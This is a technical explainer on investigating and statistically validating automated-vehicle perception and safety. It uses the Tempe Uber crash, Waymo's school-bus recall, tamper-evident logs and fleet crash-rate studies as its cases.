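In 51 of the 57 crashes where the vehicle failed to brake, both perception and control broke their contracts, though not always at the same moment. Perception alone was at fault in five, and control alone in one. Investigators who stopped at the first faulty component would therefore usually have missed the other.

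Goyal and colleagues then divided control into a planner, which calculates how far the car can safely drive, and a decision module, which applies the brakes. Before the crashes, the planner failed in 49 cases and the decision module in 44, and both failed in 41 of these. Some of the planner's errors occurred even when perception had correctly located the cars in the lane. Many problems arose when another car was only partly in the lane, because a small error in its estimated sideways position or orientation made the lane look free.

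In three crashes, no component violated its contract. Another car hit the test car from behind and dragged it forward, and the monitoring software wrongly classified this as a frontal crash because of how a crash was defined. Engineers should therefore inspect unexplained cases instead of attributing them to the most likely component.

A broken contract before a crash is also weak evidence that it caused the crash. At least 107 of the 169 recordings with a perception violation contained no crash. The car still had room to stop during the final period of danger in only one of the 62 crashes. This number is low partly because the period of danger is defined to begin only 1 m before the braking distance, and a fast car covers that metre almost at once. The braking distance is calculated for a stationary car ahead and a test car that brakes at 4.6 m/s², a value that Goyal and colleagues say they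 estimated by eye from the literature.

The method would be harder to apply to real drives. With a reconstruction error of 2 m, it would be impossible to tell from any measured error below 4 m whether a perception contract with a 2 m limit had been met.

### Tempe: six seconds of changing labels

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the 2018 crash in Tempe in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The vehicle was travelling at about 45 mph, or 20 m/s. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists what the system recorded:

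| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
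| 1.5 | Unknown | Static, partly in the vehicle's path |

For the first four seconds, the system did not place her in the vehicle's path. Checking the vehicle's own log against a rule to keep clear of objects in that path would therefore have found no violation until 1.5 s before the impact. A rule against changes in an object's class, as in Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, would have flagged the problem more than three seconds earlier.

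The changing labels did so much damage because, by design, the software ignored an object's earlier positions when predicting its path if the object's label had changed. Those positions would have shown her walking steadily across the road. Instead, the software started again each time from one location and assumed that a "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel along its lane.

A perception contract that limited only position error might have held the whole time. Radar detected her when the vehicle was about 110 m away. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase braking by up to 5 m/s³, so it needed about 42 m to stop from 45 mph. It had enough distance to stop, but it never predicted that she would cross.

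Planning added to the problem by suppressing braking for one second after the system detected an emergency, because Uber was worried about false alarms. If, after that second, braking within the set limits could no longer prevent the collision, the system only warned the operator and slowed gradually. According to the NTSB's final report, the system recognised the emergency 1.2 s before the impact, which left 0.2 s after the suppression ended.

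Investigators also could not tell from the vehicle's log why the operator failed to intervene, so they used video from a camera inside the vehicle and her phone records, which showed that she had been streaming a television programme. They found that Uber could have checked its operators' behaviour from recordings but rarely did, and that its inadequate safety culture contributed to her distraction. Tracing the violation only to perception, planning, control or another road user would have left out the roles of the operator and the company.

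### School buses: one violation, several causes

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly passed such buses in Austin, Texas. A car's log that omitted the bus would have shown no violation, but cameras on the buses recorded the cars.

Waymo attributes the behaviour to a software release of 20 August 2025 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars slowed or stopped for the bus, so they had detected it. But the release had changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users, and it sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way. On this account, the software failed both in its predictions and in how it ranked two rules, because it gave making way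 for a bus priority over staying stopped for it.

Waymo found the first known case, on 22 September, through its own monitoring, and the police had issued no citation. Its engineers identified the cause in October after noticing that such events had become more frequent. The company had updated all the affected cars by 17 November and recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December. It reported no collisions related to the behaviour.

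Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, while Tanya Topka, the head of defect investigations at NHTSA, had asked the company about 19 incidents that the school district had documented. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts only citations that Waymo attributed to the fault and the second counts every recorded passing. An auditor would have to match the events one by one to find out whether the incidents Waymo did not link to the fault had other causes.

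Later events suggest at least one other cause. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had documented 23 incidents by late January 2026 and that, according to a spokesman, they had continued after the recall. On 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers passed the same bus.

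Seen from the bus, this incident looks just like the fault that led to the recall. Only Waymo's records and the exchange with the assistant show the difference. Both the human assistant and the software contributed to the error. The assistant gave the wrong answer, but the car sent the question because its software had not resolved it, and the car then acted on the answer although the signals were still active.

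The preliminary findings do not establish the probable cause. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB is also examining another passing on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the defect, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo as saying it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is weaker evidence than a record of no violations would be, because not every passing leads to a citation, and the September case did not.

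### Logs that reveal tampering

An investigator who relies on a manufacturer's log needs to know that nobody has altered it. One common safeguard is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any data into a short fingerprint, and it is practically impossible to find different data with the same fingerprint. For each new record r(i), the recorder calculates

h(i) = H( h(i−1), r(i) )

Each fingerprint depends on its record and the fingerprint before it. If somebody changes the estimated gap in record 500 from 50 m to 55 m, fingerprint 500 and all later fingerprints no longer match.

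A manufacturer could still recalculate the whole chain after making the change. To make this detectable, the car can send its latest fingerprint to an independent body at regular intervals, such as once a minute. If someone later altered an older record, the recalculated chain would not match the fingerprints already sent. Deleting the end of the log would also be detectable, because a fingerprint held by the independent body would have no matching record. Only records made since the last fingerprint was sent could still be changed without detection, and the recorder can protect these by signing each one with a secret key in secure hardware.

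These safeguards do not ensure that the records are accurate. If the network reports 55 m when the gap is 50 m, the hash chain preserves the wrong number. The chain also cannot reveal an event that the recorder never stored, although requiring a numbered record every tenth of a second makes an interruption visible.

### What an outside auditor can check

Raw sensor data is bulky, shows people's faces and may reveal trade secrets, so an auditor may receive only the processed log. With that log, the auditor can still:

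- recalculate every rule on the logged estimates and compare the result with the manufacturer's report
- look for objects that change class, vanish or appear at close range
- check that logged speeds agree with changes in position, and braking requests with measured deceleration
- compare the log with police reports, bus cameras or data from other vehicles

These checks can expose false reports and many inconsistent estimates, but they cannot reveal a pedestrian whom the network never detected and no outside camera recorded.

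The manufacturer could let an auditor look for such cases without handing over all the raw data. It would deposit fingerprints of the data when the car records it. The auditor would later choose segments at random, receive the raw data only for those, and use the fingerprints to check that the manufacturer had not replaced or edited it. If 5% of segments contained a missed object, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one, though somebody would still have to notice the object in the images.

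Official investigators also depend on the company for much of their evidence. In the Tempe case, Uber supplied a summary of the events and, at the NTSB's request, a playback of the sensor data. The investigators built their timeline from this material, and an Uber employee was in the group that produced the technical report. The Volvo's factory-installed recorders provided a separate record of the vehicle's movements, but not of what Uber's software had perceived.

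The same limit applies to a more recent claim. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck and slightly injured a child who had run into the street from behind a parked SUV. Blad quotes Waymo's statement that its system detected the child "immediately" as she began to emerge, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. An auditor could check the speeds against the car's motion data. The auditor would need the raw images or laser data to check "immediately", because the detection log shows when the software first reported the child but not when she first became visible.

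## What fleet data can show about rare failures

A recording can show what went wrong on one drive, but not how often that failure occurs. Only a large fleet drives enough to encounter a failure that happens once in millions of hours. Even then, a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than the fleet's mileage suggests.

### Thirty million hours without a failure

Suppose the following car runs into the car ahead at a constant rate of λ times per hour. The probability of no such crash in n hours is e^(−λn). If a fleet has had none, the 95% upper limit on λ is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

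e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

A claim of at most one failure in ten million hours requires 30 million hours of driving without a failure. A thousand cars that each drive ten hours a day would need more than eight years to accumulate those hours.

ISO 21448 uses the same formula to plan test drives. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) that a test planned for zero failures ends at the first failure. The developer cannot simply keep driving to make up for it, because that would raise the chance of passing an unsafe system. The test is hard to pass even for a good system. A fleet that averages one failure per 20 million hours, half the rate the claim allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a failure.

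Waymo publishes real cases of a zero count. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page reports no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in three areas up to June 2026. Applying the formula to its mileage gives these limits:

| Area | Driverless miles | Upper limit per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
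| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo lists all three as a 100% reduction. The Los Angeles record is strong evidence of an improvement, but the Atlanta record is weaker evidence because drivers at the human benchmark would have had a 15% chance of a clean record there.

In 2016, the research organisation RAND estimated that showing statistically that autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers would take hundreds of millions to billions of kilometres of driving. Driverless fleets fell far short of that for years. In 2020, Waymo drove only 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a driver. By June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) across all its cities, so the lower end of RAND's range is now within reach. Waymo still considers its mileage too small for a separate result on deaths.

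Direct evidence about perception is far more expensive, because somebody has to label the images. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) uses German traffic statistics to estimate the cost of testing for fatal errors. Even under its most favourable assumptions, which include labelling only one image for every 10 m of driving, a test would need 1.5 trillion images. Labelling them by hand would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Automatic labelling would reduce the cost, but its errors would have to be rarer than the failures it is meant to find.

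### When the hours stop counting

The 3/n limit assumes a constant failure rate. Suppose a fleet drives 30 million hours without a failure, but only 1% of those hours are in fog. Those 300,000 hours are compatible with one failure in every 100,000 hours of fog. If the fleet moves to a city with fog 10% of the time, it could fail once every million hours, ten times the limit calculated from its full record.

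The hours must also be independent. A thousand cars running the same software in the same storm do not provide a thousand separate tests, because whatever causes an error in one will probably cause it in the rest. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because of floods. A fleet can go months without such an event and then have dozens of failures in an afternoon.

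The assumption developers break most often is that the software stays the same. With a new release every 30 days, the thousand cars drive 300,000 hours per release, enough to support a claim of one failure in 100,000 hours. Hours from earlier releases count only if the developer can show the update did not make anything worse. The release behind Waymo's school-bus recall introduced a fault that no amount of earlier driving could have revealed.

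Waymo combines crash data from all its software releases, explaining that smaller subsets would have less statistical power. This is a reasonable way to find out whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but it doesn't establish that the next release is safe. Waymo relies on its safety case for that. The combined data also doesn't establish that the service will be safe in new places. Waymo notes that its current cities get no appreciable snow, so its record contains almost no evidence about winter driving.

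### Two sensor systems in the same fog

Redundancy seems to offer a way around the mileage problem. Suppose a car has two perception systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, and either can detect the car ahead without the other. If each fails in one hour out of 10,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with probability

1/10,000 · 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

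To test the pair directly, engineers would need 300 million hours without a joint failure. To test each system separately, they need only about 37,000 hours each. (The figure is slightly above 30,000 because each test must be stricter for the two together to reach 95% confidence.)

The systems must be independent. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that sensors with overlapping fields of view are redundant but not independent if the software needs all of them to model the surroundings.

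Fog can defeat even separate systems. Suppose one in ten of each system's failures occurs in fog so dense that it blinds both. They then fail together about once in 100,000 hours, a thousand times as often as the multiplication predicted. If they always fail together, the second system adds nothing, and the rate stays at one in 10,000. Gottschalk and colleagues give the general formula for two systems that each fail with a small probability p:

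p_both ≈ ρ·p + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between their failures, from 0 if they are uncorrelated to 1 if they always coincide. If p is 1/10,000, even a correlation of 0.01 raises the joint failure rate to about one in a million hours. ρ must be no larger than about p to preserve most of the benefit.

Proving that ρ is so small takes about as much data as testing the two systems together, roughly 270 million hours by Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, because the only way to learn how often they fail together is to observe them together for long enough.

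Gottschalk and colleagues also measured the correlation between small networks that classified images of letters and everyday objects. Two networks trained on the same letters had a correlation of 0.71. Training them on separate images reduced this to about 0.58, while changing the architecture made almost no difference. A special training method could bring the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. These are toy problems with error rates of 9% or more, so the numbers do not apply to a camera and a radar, but they do show that networks cannot be assumed independent just because they were trained separately.

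If engineers know the shared cause, they can account for it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends splitting the data by cause and estimating the failure rates separately. For example, suppose fog occurs in 1% of hours, and each of two systems fails in one foggy hour out of 200 and one clear hour out of 20,000. Each system still fails about once in 10,000 hours overall. But even if the two fail independently within the fog, they fail together about once in four million hours, 25 times the rate obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates. This calculation covers only the causes engineers have identified. General models of dependent failures avoid that limitation, but their parameters are hard to estimate from rare events.

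### Measuring conformance from random logs

Fleet data are better suited to a more frequent event, an estimate that falls outside its perception contract. To measure how often this happens, engineers can proceed as follows:

1. Each car saves the raw sensor data from ten-second segments that it selects at random during normal driving.
2. Engineers draw 3,000 of these segments from as many different drives as possible, since errors in neighbouring images are correlated.
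3. They reconstruct the true gap in each segment by relabelling.
4. They count a segment as non-conforming if any estimate in it lies outside the contract.

If all 3,000 segments conform, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the non-conforming share, with 95% confidence. If six do not conform, the measured share is 0.2% and the upper limit is just under 0.4%. Even 0.1% would allow one non-conforming segment in less than three hours of driving, so the result can check the contract but cannot prove that failures are rare.

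The sample needs enough segments from difficult conditions, and engineers can deliberately include more of them as long as they correct for it. Suppose rain accounts for 5% of driving but half of the 3,000 sampled segments. If 15 of the rainy segments and 3 of the dry ones do not conform, the failure rates are 1% and 0.2%. Weighted by actual driving, the overall rate is 0.24%, while a simple count would give 0.6%.

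Gottschalk and colleagues advise against saving money by leaving out segments in which nothing dangerous seems to be happening, because some fatal crashes with automated driving began in situations that a person would have considered harmless. But they also assume that images taken 10 m apart are nearly independent, which is optimistic, since a single 16-second miss at 20 m/s would count as 32 separate errors.

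### Why hard braking selects the wrong sample

Many fleets upload data only after a trigger such as hard braking, a collision or a human takeover. These recordings are useful for finding faults, but a failure rate calculated from them can be too high or too low.

If 200 of 100,000 car-following segments contain an estimate outside the contract, the true failure rate is 0.2%. Suppose the car brakes hard in 1,000 of the segments, including 20 of the 200 with failures. An engineer who receives only the hard-braking segments would calculate a failure rate of 2%, ten times too high, and would not see the other 180 failures.

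Suppose an update makes perception worse, so that in 10 of the 20 cases the car no longer detects the obstacle at all and therefore doesn't brake. The rate in the uploaded data falls to about 1%, and the update looks like an improvement.

Crash reports also cover only events that meet the reporting criteria, and those criteria can change. The US rules originally covered any physical contact but have set higher thresholds since June 2025 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). A drop in reports after that date therefore may not mean fewer crashes.

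The content of the reports is selective too, since the operators write them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the written accounts and compared the results with the coded fields in the same reports. The contact points showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other party in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. Jang attributes this to the way operators describe events. Towing is also misleading, because operators tow a car that cannot resume automated driving, even if the damage is slight. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, against 159 in which only the other party was, although the automated vehicle was usually the one hit.

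### An indicator for late detections

The safety performance indicators that UL 4600 calls for can reveal a broken assumption in the safety case long before there are enough crashes to count. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives a simple example, the number of times per mile an object detector disagrees with other sensors. Counting these disagreements requires no labels, but it cannot reveal an object that all the sensors miss.

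Engineers could track how often the following car is late to detect a cut-in. In an earlier example, perception had 0.2 s of the half-second response time. Suppose the safety case claims that perception takes longer than 0.2 s in no more than one cut-in out of 1,000. The indicator is then the share of late detections in a random sample of cut-ins, with the delay measured from when the other car actually entered the lane, not from when it was first detected.

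The indicator also needs a threshold for action. With 10,000 cut-ins a month, the claim allows ten late detections on average. Chance alone would produce 20 or more in about one month out of 300, so 20 is a sensible alarm level. If the true rate doubled, the alarm would go off in about half the months. After an alarm, the developer could restrict the ODD or withdraw the latest release while it looked for the cause.

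Developers learn more from the indicator if they count separately for each release, city and type of weather, because an average can hide a sharp increase in one of them. Other indicators can test assumptions unrelated to the network, such as how often lead cars brake harder than 8 m/s². ISO 21448 already requires developers to monitor vehicles in the field, which can include checking the estimate of residual risk they made at release.

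### The fleet studies of 2025 and 2026

Nearly all the large studies concern Waymo, because other operators publish little or nothing about their mileage. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did the most independent study. They read reports of 977 incidents involving several companies and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles.

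A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues (2025) covered 56.7 million miles, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports its main results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo.

| Study | Driverless miles | Outcome | Comparison group | Difference |
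|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to the police | Human drivers in the same areas and years | 68% fewer |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Suspected serious injuries | Human drivers | 85% fewer |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Bodily-injury claims | All insured drivers | 92% fewer |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Bodily-injury claims | Drivers of the newest cars | 90% fewer |
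| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with serious or fatal injuries | Human drivers, weighted by where Waymo drives | 95% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | The same, corrected for unreported crashes | 82% fewer |

Different methods agree, so a large reduction in crashes is very likely for the streets and years studied. The size of the reduction is less certain because it depends on the comparison group. Two defensible benchmarks for human drivers in San Francisco differ by a factor of about five. Teoh and colleagues give a rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo gives 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from weighting the benchmark towards the dense parts of the city where Waymo's cars drive most.

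Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects that human driving is too low a standard for judging Waymo's safety. Teoh and colleagues agree that outperforming human drivers does not make a vehicle safe, since the human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Calculating a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers would require knowing how many miles they drive, and nobody has that figure.

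Another complication is that nobody was on board in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that cause injury. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%. This is a good argument that empty cars are not the main reason for the lower crash rates.

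The studies provide much less evidence about individual cities and rare crash types. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this figure is based on two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes. There were no deaths in the 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over that distance.

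### What a low crash rate says about perception

Rear-end crashes are the closest match to the running example. In the IIHS data on two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead twice, where human drivers would have done so about 22 times. Jang found a similar pattern across all operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. These figures would be hard to explain if perception often lost the car ahead for several seconds.

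But most perception errors never cause a crash. If the lead car brakes hard in one ten-second period out of 1,000, about 999 out of 1,000 late detections have no consequences. A fleet with two crashes could therefore have had thousands of late detections. Crash counts also leave out cases where other drivers swerve or brake to avoid a car that has made a mistake, and they would have left out the passed school buses because nobody was hit.

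Crash counts also provide little information about false detections. About half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and these have fallen by only 48%, compared with 96% for crashes at intersections. This could be because other drivers follow too closely or because Waymo's cars brake for phantom obstacles. To distinguish between these causes, an investigator needs to know what the car had detected when it braked.

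A crash rate measures the whole vehicle, including its speed, its brakes and how cautiously it is programmed to drive. The rate can fall after an update that makes perception worse, if the same update makes the car follow other vehicles at a greater distance.
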